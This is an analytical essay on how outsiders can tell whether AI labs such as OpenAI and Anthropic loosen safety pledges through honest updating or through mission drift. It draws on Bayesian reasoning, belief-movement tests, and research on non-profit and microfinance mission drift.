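# Telling strategic updating from mission drift at AI labs

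## The promises in dispute and the possible explanations for changing them

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems began by promising to put safety and the public good ahead of profit. They now compete for the lead in AI capabilities and publish less of their research, and they have loosened written pledges. The companies say experience taught them better. Their critics say money changed what the companies want, or at least what they find easy to believe.

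Three terms distinguish these claims. *Strategic updating* is changing a plan or pledge because new evidence changed the organisation's judgement of what best serves its stated mission. *Mission drift* is a gradual move of an organisation's actual goals away from its stated mission, whether or not anyone intends it. *Commercial rationalization* is adopting a mission-based reason for a change whose real cause is revenue, funding or competition. People who rationalize may believe the reason they give, which is a large part of why outsiders find rationalization hard to detect.

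### The companies and why their founders started them

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk also wanted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before Google did, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

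OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and restructured again in 2025. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, puts the non-profit foundation's stake after the restructuring at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, and describes the foundation as having ceded control. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that a non-profit board still controls the company. Gioino's figures and Olson's statement about the board can both be right, since a minority stake does not settle who controls the board.

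Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021. Several of its founders came from the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3, an early large language model. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and was not confident that this would go well. It also gave three reasons for building large models itself: some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and proving that large models are dangerous requires large models.

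A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. The term is relative, so a model can stop being one without changing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) chose as frontier companies the five that led in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

### What the written pledges look like

A *frontier safety framework* is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling and colleagues found twelve companies with such a framework.

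At the core of the early frameworks was the *if-then commitment*, a pledge of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y will be in place, or we delay". Anthropic's rule on weapons, put into plain words, came to roughly this:

> If a model could help people with modest resources and expertise make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will have filters that block such help and stronger protection against theft of the model. It will not release the model until it has them.

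A lab that writes such a rule before the dangerous model exists has little to lose by being strict. The rule also lets outsiders notice if the lab later lowers its standard. In practice, the harder part was telling whether the "if" condition had been met. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came close to the thresholds, but its tests could not establish whether they had crossed them. The company switched on the weapons safeguards in May 2025 and describes its approach in such unclear cases as precautionary.

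### Three disputed changes

The oldest dispute is over Anthropic's place at the frontier. In 2023 the company wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic now competes to have the best model on the market, and some people who followed it early on say they expected it to stay slightly behind its competitors.

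OpenAI has become less open since its founding. In its 2015 announcement, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work "as papers, blog posts, or code", and promised to share any patents with the world. It has since withheld much of the technical detail of its leading models.

The third dispute is about the frameworks themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped its pledge to hold back models that it could not make safe enough. OpenAI had revised its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Some safety experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories, while others objected to what it removed. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind and found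 that both companies had made some commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

### Five explanations

At least five different things could lie behind a change of this kind.

1. New evidence about risk. The lab learned that a danger was smaller, larger or harder to measure than it had thought. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, because it did not know what the effects on society would be; Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that "a misplaced worry".
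2. New evidence about rivals or governments. The danger looks the same as before, but the plan relied on other people who did not do their part. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other labs would act once models reached its thresholds, and in 2026 it reported that government action had been slow.
3. Pressure, openly conceded. The lab admits that it needs money or cannot afford to fall behind. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, it explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars and wanted to raise capital "while still serving our mission".
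4. Rationalization, sincere or not. The cause is commercial and the stated reason is the mission. Altman attributes OpenAI's purchases of huge amounts of computing power, on relatively small revenue, to a belief in universal prosperity; The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats his principles as a justification for the company's business decisions.
5. A promise that outsiders had misread. The lab never pledged what people thought they heard. Anthropic's sentence about not advancing capabilities explains why it withheld one kind of research, and someone could easily take it for a pledge never to build the leading model.

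A change that really does come from new evidence about risk or about other people's conduct is strategic updating. A change that a lab admits it made under pressure is harder to classify. A lab that says "we need the money, and without it we cannot pursue the mission at all" may be making a sound judgement about its mission, or it may be describing the first step of mission drift with unusual candour. The admission shows that the lab isn't hiding the pressure, but it does little to settle which of these is true.

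One sentence can also fit several explanations. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He could mean that Anthropic expected its rivals to follow, saw that they did not, and concluded that a pause by one company would protect nobody. He could equally be admitting that Anthropic did not want to lose. Kaplan made the first argument explicitly, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, but the quotation doesn't show whether that argument led to the decision or only made it more comfortable.

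Decisions also usually have more than one cause. Anthropic attributes its 2026 revision to ambiguous test results, slow governments, and safeguards that it thinks no single company could achieve. Commercial pressure was present too, so it is usually more useful to ask whether the lab would have made the same change if the change had earned it nothing.

Mission drift is a change in a company's goals over years, so identifying it requires a longer view than the other explanations do. A company could make ten changes, each for a respectable reason, and end up no longer pursuing its original goals. But one plainly commercial decision, such as selling a product or taking an investor's money, does not prove that the goals have changed.

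### A justified change and a kept promise

People arguing about these changes often conflate whether the evidence justified a change with whether the change broke a promise on which others had relied. A change can be justified by the evidence and still break such a promise.

An engineer might have turned down a better-paid job in 2024 because Anthropic had pledged not to train models that it could not make safe, and a legislator might have seen less need for a law for the same reason. If new evidence then showed that a pause by one company would help nobody, Anthropic might be right to drop the pledge. But the engineer and the legislator would already have acted on it, and they would not recover what they gave up, even if Anthropic had a good argument for the change in 2026.

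Reactions to the new RSP divide along this line more than the people reacting seem to notice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reviewers at the research institute GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice, though they worried that other labs would use the revision as an excuse. They were mostly judging whether the new policy is good. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi starts from trust, asking how far Anthropic broke its promises and whether it benefited from the way people had responded to them. Someone could consistently agree with GovAI on the policy and with Anthropic's harshest critics on the promise.

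OpenAI's retreat from publishing shows the reverse case. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI warned that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. A reader of the Charter therefore had notice, and would find it hard to claim a broken promise when the papers became less detailed. Notice does not make each later decision justified. If OpenAI withheld a result to keep competitors from copying it, then the reason it had announced was not the reason it acted on. (People who joined or gave money in 2015 had read no such warning, so they have a better complaint.)

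Whether a lab made a promise depends on how it presented its policy. Anthropic now writes that it always planned the RSP as "a living document". Nine months earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can make a commitment and reserve the right to revise it. But it was reasonable for people to rely on the word "commitment". A lab has a weak defence in saying it was misread if it knows that outsiders take a pledge to be firmer than it is and gains staff or goodwill from their mistake.

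### Why the conduct alone does not settle it

Strategic updating is hard to tell from mission drift mainly because these labs adopted missions that call for commercially attractive behaviour. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models, which also gives it a mission-based reason to build them.

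Suppose one lab cares only about safety and believes that the best safety research requires the best models, while another cares only about revenue and knows that customers pay for the best models. Both will raise billions, hire the same researchers and train the largest system they can, so an outsider who sees either one launch a frontier model learns almost nothing about its motive. The other disputed changes also fit both motives. Withholding research keeps dangerous methods from careless people and valuable methods from competitors. Dropping a pledge to pause avoids a sacrifice that might have been useless and would certainly have been expensive.

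In a 2023 essay, Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem, describing a "difficult trade-off" between speeding up dangerous technology and falling so far behind that its safety work would no longer matter. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, objected that it didn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face enormous pressure to accelerate. The objection seems right, because a company that judges this trade-off for itself, with its own revenue on one side, needs to explain what keeps that revenue from biasing its judgement.

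Personal wealth strengthens the suspicion but does not settle it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that he had agreed with the original promise to work free from the need for financial returns, and that his stake in the for-profit arm might now be worth close to $30 billion. That stake gives him a very strong motive to believe that the for-profit arm serves humanity, but the belief could still be true. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony at the same trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, and someone with no shares might have reached the same conclusion.

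Even the stated mission can change, which leaves outsiders without a fixed standard. Gioino compared nine years of OpenAI's tax filings and counted six changes to the mission statement. Every version up to the filing for 2023 included the phrase about financial return and some mention of safe AI. The version for 2024 has neither, and gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, reads the change as an explicit signal that profit now ranks above safety. The timing supports this reading, since in late 2024 investors had put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured. But OpenAI had already given the same mission in the Charter six years earlier, alongside a section on long-term safety, so the deletion is weaker evidence of a change of heart than it first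 appears. Ebrahim's narrower point still holds, that it is hard to hold a board to a goal that its mission leaves out.

Asking labs for their reasons is of limited help, because a lab that had rationalized its decision would also give an explanation, quite possibly a long and sincere one. In the safety roadmap that accompanies its new policy, Anthropic distinguishes revising a goal because its understanding has improved from revising it because it "simply can't execute", and says it will try to avoid the latter. Altman has promised that OpenAI will be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change. These commitments are still useful. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening, and they credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 revision at length.

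Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised a version of the question in court, namely whether the change of structure had compromised the original mission or preserved it. After weeks of testimony about motives and money, the trial ended in May 2026 on procedural grounds (Axios, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026), leaving the question unanswered.

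## What honest updating would look like from outside

Honest labs and drifting labs make many of the same decisions, but not necessarily equally often. An outsider who can estimate how often each kind of lab would make a particular decision can work out how much that decision should change her view of the lab. Probability theory also limits how an honest mind can change.

### Four loosened pledges and one cause

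Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a lab is drifting from its mission rather than updating honestly (leaving rationalization aside for now). The lab then loosens a pledge. She thinks an honest lab would have loosened it with probability 0.3 and a drifting lab with probability 0.6. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, which doubles the odds to 2 to 1 and raises the probability of drift from 50% to 67%.

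Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so she would also end at 67% with 0.03 and 0.06. Arguing that a drifting lab would very likely have done what this lab did is therefore not enough. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic's list of questions for Anthropic's staff, includes a question about the other half of the calculation, which is how likely all the evidence would be if Anthropic were truthful about itself.

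Suppose the lab loosens four pledges independently of one another, each with a ratio of 2. The odds of drift become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that the pledges are loosened independently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of its new policy, ties some of the company's later safeguards to the government help it had hoped for. If governments do nothing, every pledge that rested on this hope fails at once. Both kinds of lab would then loosen all four, and after the first loosening the observer would learn almost nothing from the other three. Suppose that once a lab has loosened the first pledge, it loosens each of the others with probability 0.9 if it is honest and 0.95 if it is drifting. Each of those three then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, and the four together bring the probability of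 drift to 70%.

So an observer should group changes by cause before counting them, but she shouldn't rely on the lab's own grouping. A lab that has loosened many pledges looks better if it can attribute all the changes to one cause.

The 0.3 and 0.6 are invented, and much of the disagreement about the labs is over numbers like these. Someone who thinks most sensible labs would have loosened the pledge might put the ratio at 1.2. He would need four independent loosenings to reach the 67% the first observer reached after one.

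### Why a rational believer cannot predict her next move

The observer also has to be willing to lower her estimate of drift when a lab keeps its pledge. If a drifting lab keeps the pledge with probability 0.4 and an honest lab keeps it with probability 0.7, her probability of drift should fall from 50% to 36% if the pledge is kept and rise to 67% if it is loosened. At the start, she gives the pledge a 55% chance of being kept and a 45% chance of being loosened. Her expected belief afterwards is therefore 0.45 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0.36, which is 0.5, the same as her starting belief.

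Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named this principle in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E, it reads:

> P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The belief before the evidence should equal the average of the two possible beliefs after it, weighted by how likely each is. So an unlikely large change in one direction has to balance a likely small change in the other. A person who knows she will be more confident next year should be more confident now.

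Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite habit with the witch trials, as the priest Friedrich Spee described them in 1631. A wicked life was taken as proof that the accused was guilty, and so was a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Some critics of AI labs reason the same way, treating a loosened pledge as proof of greed and a tightened one as proof of skill at public relations. A critic can reasonably hold that tightening a pledge is only weak evidence of honesty. But if she counts loosening as evidence of drift, she has to count not loosening as at least some evidence against it.

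The same rule applies to labs. If a lab's leaders can predict that in two years they will think it's pointless for one company to pause, then either they should mostly think so already or they expect something other than evidence to change their minds.

### Why policies can move one way without drift

*Silent Revision* (2026) estimates that about three quarters of the changes labs have made to their safety frameworks weaken, remove or relocate a commitment. This one-sided pattern doesn't prove that the labs' reasons are dishonest, because conservation of expected evidence, the principle that honest beliefs can't move in a predictable direction, applies to beliefs rather than policies.

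Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model could help someone build a weapon, so it adopts a strict rule until it has finished testing. If the tests are reliable, there is an 80% chance that they will clear the model and the lab will drop the rule. Anyone can predict that the lab will probably drop it, yet the lab's expected belief about the danger after testing is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the same as before. Doctors do the same when they watch a patient closely in the first week on a new drug and less closely afterwards.

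Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, gives a related defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal essay published alongside the policy. He writes that he always regarded the original as a "v1" that the company would keep revising. He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. He had also thought at the time that one goal, protecting a model from state-backed thieves, looked unachievable if AI advanced very quickly, but that it was worth agreeing on the goal anyway and working something out later.

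This accounts for one-sided revisions without any drift in the company's goals, but it is a weaker defence than in the weapons example, where the lab drops its rule because it has learned that the model is safe. On Karnofsky's account, the company set some goals without being sure it could meet them, partly in the hope that regulation would arrive. A lab that expects to loosen a rule can say so when it adopts the rule. If it doesn't, the later loosening counts against its candour even if its reasoning was sound. Karnofsky himself holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

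### Testing whether beliefs move too much or too little

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the principle into a statistical test. The test is useful because it requires only the sequence of probabilities the believer held. The tester doesn't need to know what evidence the believer saw or what it should have meant.

If p is the probability a person assigns to a claim, the *movement* of her belief is the sum of the squared changes in p. Its *uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when she is certain. For a rational believer, movement equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty. So someone who keeps changing her mind by large amounts should, on average, be learning something and becoming more certain.

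In an example from Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. Her estimate starts at 0.25, with uncertainty 3/16. If the first toss is heads, her estimate rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, her estimate drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

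When a belief changes from p to q in a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational believer's expected q is p, so this difference is zero on average.

Suppose a lab published its probability that a pause by one company would be useless, and it rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16. If the probability rose in one step, the movement is 0.4 squared, which is also 0.16. If it rose in four steps of 0.1, the movement is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. In the second case, the lab has become much surer with very little movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that confirmation bias, when strong enough, produces this pattern on average, and one would expect roughly the same from people sliding towards a convenient conclusion.

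Neither path is evidence of anything by itself. The match in the one-step case is automatic, because 2p − 1 is zero when p is 0.5, so any jump from there balances, however foolish. The slow path can be honest. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will lose an election if he makes a single gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, so if he never makes one, a rational observer becomes certain he will win through small steps in the same direction. A lab that grows more confident in a safeguard with each month that passes without an incident may likewise be updating rationally. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without further assumptions, a tester can't reject any single path with reasonable confidence for having too little movement.

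If someone starts at 0.5, updates honestly and eventually learns the truth, their total movement should exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time. Exceeding it takes about four full swings between 0.1 and 0.9, which nobody accuses the labs of making.

To catch a milder bias, a tester has to pool many paths. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb, which would take 75 paths like the slow one above. The test also requires forecasts stated as numbers. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was an internal method for finding ways past the company's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and reports reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. An outsider can compare the dates, but she can't calculate a squared change from the words "moderate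 confidence".

More data would not fix every weakness of the test. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests would be better at detecting drift towards one particular conclusion, which is what critics suspect. Their test also cannot detect evidence that the believer ignored, so a lab that declined to run an embarrassing study would pass. People with no obvious motive also fail the test. More than three thousand forecasters, predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events, moved their beliefs on average 20% more than their gains in certainty justified.

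### Eight things an outsider can check

Without published probabilities, outsiders have to rely on rougher signs. The three explanations predict different things about each of them, though only as tendencies.

| What to check | Strategic updating | Mission drift | Commercial rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of the decisive evidence | The lab says beforehand what would change its mind, and that evidence arrives | Reasons vary from one change to the next | The reason first appears together with the change |
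| Timing | The change follows the evidence | Changes accumulate with no clear trigger | The change comes just before a launch or funding round that the old rule would hinder |
| Direction | Both ways, unless the first rule was deliberately strict | Mostly towards what is cheaper, over years | Towards whatever the business needs now |
| Proportion | Large changes follow strong evidence | Small changes on little evidence add up | Weak evidence is enough for a profitable change but not for a costly one |
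| Reversal | The pledge returns when the reason for dropping it lapses | Nobody raises the pledge again | A new reason replaces the old one |
| Cost | The lab accepts real losses for the mission | It accepts fewer as the years pass | It accepts losses that bring in something else |
| Private and public reasons | They agree | They agree, because the staff's own goals have moved | They differ if the lab is insincere and agree if it is sincere |
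| People without a stake | Many reach the same view from the same evidence | Insiders and outsiders grow apart | Outsiders find the reason too weak for the change |

The tests overlap. A change that comes just before a launch often also saves money, so multiplying eight likelihood ratios would repeat the mistake of counting one cause four times.

Advance notice is probably the most useful of the eight, because a lab can't have invented a reason afterwards if it published that reason beforehand. A lab can game this by naming something that was going to happen anyway. In a competitive industry, rivals were always likely to press on, so a clause that releases a lab from its pledge when they do has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Honest labs can also fail this test because they didn't foresee what form the evidence would take. Karnofsky admits that he had underestimated the "grey zone" in which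 a company can neither make a good case that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high.

Critics should also put their predictions on record in advance. After Anthropic dropped its pledge, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had the faintest faith in the policy, and asked people not to be surprised in the same direction every time. He has a point, since observers whom the labs keep disappointing should have lowered their expectations by now. But in the comments on thezvi's post, which quotes him, one reader reported searching for a written prediction and finding none. Another recalled Yudkowsky making such predictions aloud in 2024, to Anthropic staff and some thirty other people. That is decent evidence for the people who heard him, but much weaker for everyone else. *What could be more topical on the EAF* likewise asks Anthropic's employees to write down now what evidence would make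 them leave.

The timing of a policy change can mislead observers, even when the dates are public. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates every version, so anyone can compare the dates with those of launches and investments. But coincidences are common. If a lab launches six models a year, and an observer is suspicious of any policy change in the 30 days before a launch, then a change during about half the year would look suspicious. Publication dates can also lag far behind decisions. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before it appeared. He argues that waiting until "the last possible moment" would have sent a worse signal to other companies, and thezvi, who is much more critical, agrees that it was better to announce the change early. Early notice deserves some credit, but it doesn't exclude a commercial motive, because a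 company with good lawyers can anticipate an inconvenient rule a year ahead.

The direction of a lab's policy changes and the burden they place on it are easier to judge together, since a lab can add ten easy promises while removing a demanding one. A *costly signal* is an action that reveals a motive because an organisation without that motive would find the sacrifice too great. Economists have formalised this idea in models of commitment. Anthropic's actions in November 2026 are a possible example. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, until January. It also imposed a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "costly delays".

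The delay is a move in the strict direction and probably did cost money, but it is harder to tell how much it reveals about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic announced it days after its stock market debut on 19 November, when news of a delay could no longer lower the price at which the company first sold its shares. But by then it had public shareholders to answer to, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways that are not obvious. A sacrifice that a company was forced to make is not evidence of its motives, and one that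 wins customers or recruits may make up for what the company lost.

People who update honestly are most likely to look dishonest when judged on proportion, meaning whether the size of their change matches the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A large change on weak evidence may therefore be ordinary human error. Thresholds can also turn a small change in belief into a large change in policy. If a lab will pause only when it thinks a pause is more likely than not to help, it will abandon the whole pledge when its estimate of that probability falls from 51% to 49%.

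A better test is whether equally weak evidence would also have led the lab to act against its commercial interest. Anthropic did this once, when it switched on its weapons safeguards although its tests were inconclusive. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although the same ambiguity later became one of its reasons for dropping the pledge to pause.

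The *reversal test* checks whether a lab restores a pledge when its reason for dropping it no longer holds. Karnofsky has written that a future version of the policy may tighten if the problems with the old one have mostly gone, so outsiders can look for that. The six-week delay doesn't count as restoring a pledge, because a single delay is not a standing pledge and Amodei described it as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. A lab can avoid this test by choosing a reason that never lapses, such as competition. An honest lab may also fail to restore a pledge because a second good reason has since emerged.

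Comparing private reasons with public ones exposes lying but not sincere rationalization, since people who have persuaded themselves will write the same thing in a memo as in a press release. A mismatch also doesn't always mean dishonesty. Anthropic's announcement lists slow government action among the reasons for the new policy, while Karnofsky says that he already knew the prospects for regulation were poor and mainly wanted to fix design flaws. He says the accounts differ because people had understood the purpose of the original policy differently, and he believes both are honest. That is plausible for a decision made by many people. Perfect agreement between private and public reasons could even be a bad sign, if staff write their messages expecting a court to read them one day.

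Karnofsky expects impartial reviewers to be hard to choose, because many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Outsiders also usually see only the evidence a lab chooses to release, so they may disagree with the lab because they lack information. Their agreement doesn't establish the lab's motives either. GovAI gave the new policy a qualified welcome, adding that its net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. GovAI's reviewers could be right about the policy's merits even if Anthropic adopted it for the money.

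## Mission drift and self-serving judgement in other organisations

Charities and lenders to the poor have faced accusations of mission drift for decades, and researchers have followed some of them long enough to see what happened to their missions. Psychologists have also tested how well people judge a question when they have a stake in the answer. None of this research is about AI labs, and some of it applies to them better than the rest.

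### When a new goal is legitimate

Franklin D. Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Most Americans knew it through its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. The foundation paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which went through a large trial in 1954. The results, announced in April 1955, showed that the vaccine was effective, and within two years reported polio cases in the United States fell by roughly four fifths. The foundation still had its local chapters and volunteers but much less polio to fight, and in 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis.

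The sociologist David Sills had studied the volunteers before this happened. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he described the "succession of goals", in which an organisation that has achieved its purpose, or can no longer pursue it, adopts another. He thought the foundation could take on a new cause because neither its structure nor its volunteers' attachment to it depended on polio alone.

The foundation's change of goal was legitimate, even though its staff probably also wanted to keep their jobs. Anyone could check that the old goal was close to achieved, and the foundation announced the new one, so a donor who cared only about polio could stop giving. AI labs, by contrast, say that they are still pursuing their original goals and have changed only their plans, which is much harder for a donor or an employee to check.

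Later researchers tried to distinguish adaptation from drift more generally. Debra Minkoff and Walter Powell named three possible outcomes in the title of their 2006 chapter, *Nonprofit Mission: Constancy, Responsiveness, or Deflection?* A non-profit under pressure may keep its mission, adjust it to new circumstances or let the pressure divert it from its mission. On this view, a non-profit can change its mission without failing, and it may be in trouble even if its mission statement stays the same.

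Alnoor Ebrahim, who read OpenAI's edited mission statement as a signal about profit, wrote a 2014 paper with Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair on organisations that sell something to support a social mission. They distinguished organisations whose customers are the people they mean to help from those whose customers are other people. In the second kind, sales can grow for years while the intended beneficiaries get nothing, and the board has to monitor social results separately because they won't appear in the accounts. AI labs mostly belong to the second kind, because their customers pay for useful models, while safety is supposed to benefit everyone, including people who never buy one.

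In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Zhao treated drift as a perception audiences form when an organisation's actions no longer fit its image. This explains why a necessary adaptation can damage an organisation's reputation. But by this definition, a lab that changed its goals too slowly for anyone to notice would not have drifted, and outsiders most need to detect that kind of change.

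### The average loan

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later became commercial. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) reports that the stock market flotation of Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender, made a handful of people $450 million and heightened an existing fear that such lenders would abandon the poor for better-off clients. Researchers mostly looked for this shift in average loan size, reasoning that poorer people borrow less.

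But Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011) pointed out in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions* that the average loan can rise for at least three reasons. Poor clients who repay on time may qualify for larger loans (progressive lending). The lender may take on richer clients and use the profit to serve more poor ones (cross-subsidy). Or it may take on richer clients and crowd out the poor, and only this third case is mission drift.

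Suppose a lender starts with 100 poor clients, each borrowing $100. Here are three things that might happen next.

| | Poor clients at $100 | Richer clients at $1,000 | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | $100 |
| Cross-subsidy | 150 | 20 | about $206 |
| Drift | 50 | 20 | about $357 |
| Drift with few richer clients | 50 | 5 | about $182 |

Someone who saw only the average would suspect the lender in the second row of mission drift, even though it serves 50% more poor people than it did at the start. The average can also rank lenders in the wrong order. The lender in the last row has dropped half its poor clients, yet its average loan is smaller than that of the lender in the second row. And if the original 100 clients all earned the right to borrow $200 and did so, the average would double without anyone joining or leaving.

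Armendáriz and Szafarz built a small model to show when each outcome occurs. In slightly simplified notation, the lender has a budget K and chooses how many poor clients (N₁) and richer clients (N₂) to serve:

> maximise N₁ + δN₂, subject to K = c₁N₁ + c₂N₂

Here c₁ is the net cost of serving a poor client and c₂ is the net cost of serving a richer one, after subtracting what the client brings in. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the lender values a richer client relative to a poor one.

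If c₂ is negative, the lender can cross-subsidise by spending what it earns from richer clients on the poor. If c₂ is positive, the lender compares the value it gets per dollar, which is 1/c₁ from poor clients and δ/c₂ from richer ones, and abandons the poor when c₂ is less than δc₁. Suppose a lender values a richer client half as much as a poor one, and each richer client costs $30 to serve. If each poor client costs $50, it will serve only the poor, because $30 is more than half of $50. If the cost of serving a poor client rises to $70, it will serve only richer clients, because $30 is less than half of $70.

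The lender's priorities did not change between those two decisions, even though it abandoned all its poor clients, so it would be wrong to say that it had lost its values. But it had never cared only about the poor, since a lender with δ at zero would have kept serving them whatever the cost. An AI lab could likewise drop a pledge it had kept for years, without changing its priorities, if rivals sped up and caution became more expensive. Dropping the pledge would show how much the lab had valued commercial success from the beginning.

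Costs also vary by region, which makes comparisons between lenders unreliable. Armendáriz and Szafarz compared the world's ten largest lenders. Four gave poverty reduction as their main mission, and their average loan in 2007 was about $175, against $1,065 for the other six. But all four were in Asia, while three of the other six were in Latin America, where incomes are higher. As a share of income per person, using 2006 figures, the averages were closer, at about 25% and 35%. Armendáriz and Szafarz remark that nearly every lender outside South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would count as having drifted if judged by loan size alone.

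A lender could also treat the poor badly while keeping its average loan small. In one year, Compartamos earned revenue equal to about 68% of its loans, a rough measure of the interest its clients paid. Armendáriz and Szafarz suggest that small loans at monopoly prices should perhaps also count as drift.

### What the lenders' records showed

Mersland and Strøm used rating agencies' data from 1998 to 2008 on 379 lenders in 74 countries. They found no rise in average loan size across the industry, although income per person in developing countries roughly doubled in the same years. Lending to groups and in rural areas, two other signs of serving the poor, had increased, but lenders' stated preference for women clients had weakened.

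Mersland and Strøm found that individual lenders' average loans grew with profit per client, as critics had feared, but grew more with cost per client. Relative to how much each typically varied among lenders, an increase in cost had about one and a half times the effect of an increase in profit. So a badly run lender may stop serving the poor without having become greedy, and Mersland and Strøm recommended that the industry worry less about commercialisation and more about efficiency.

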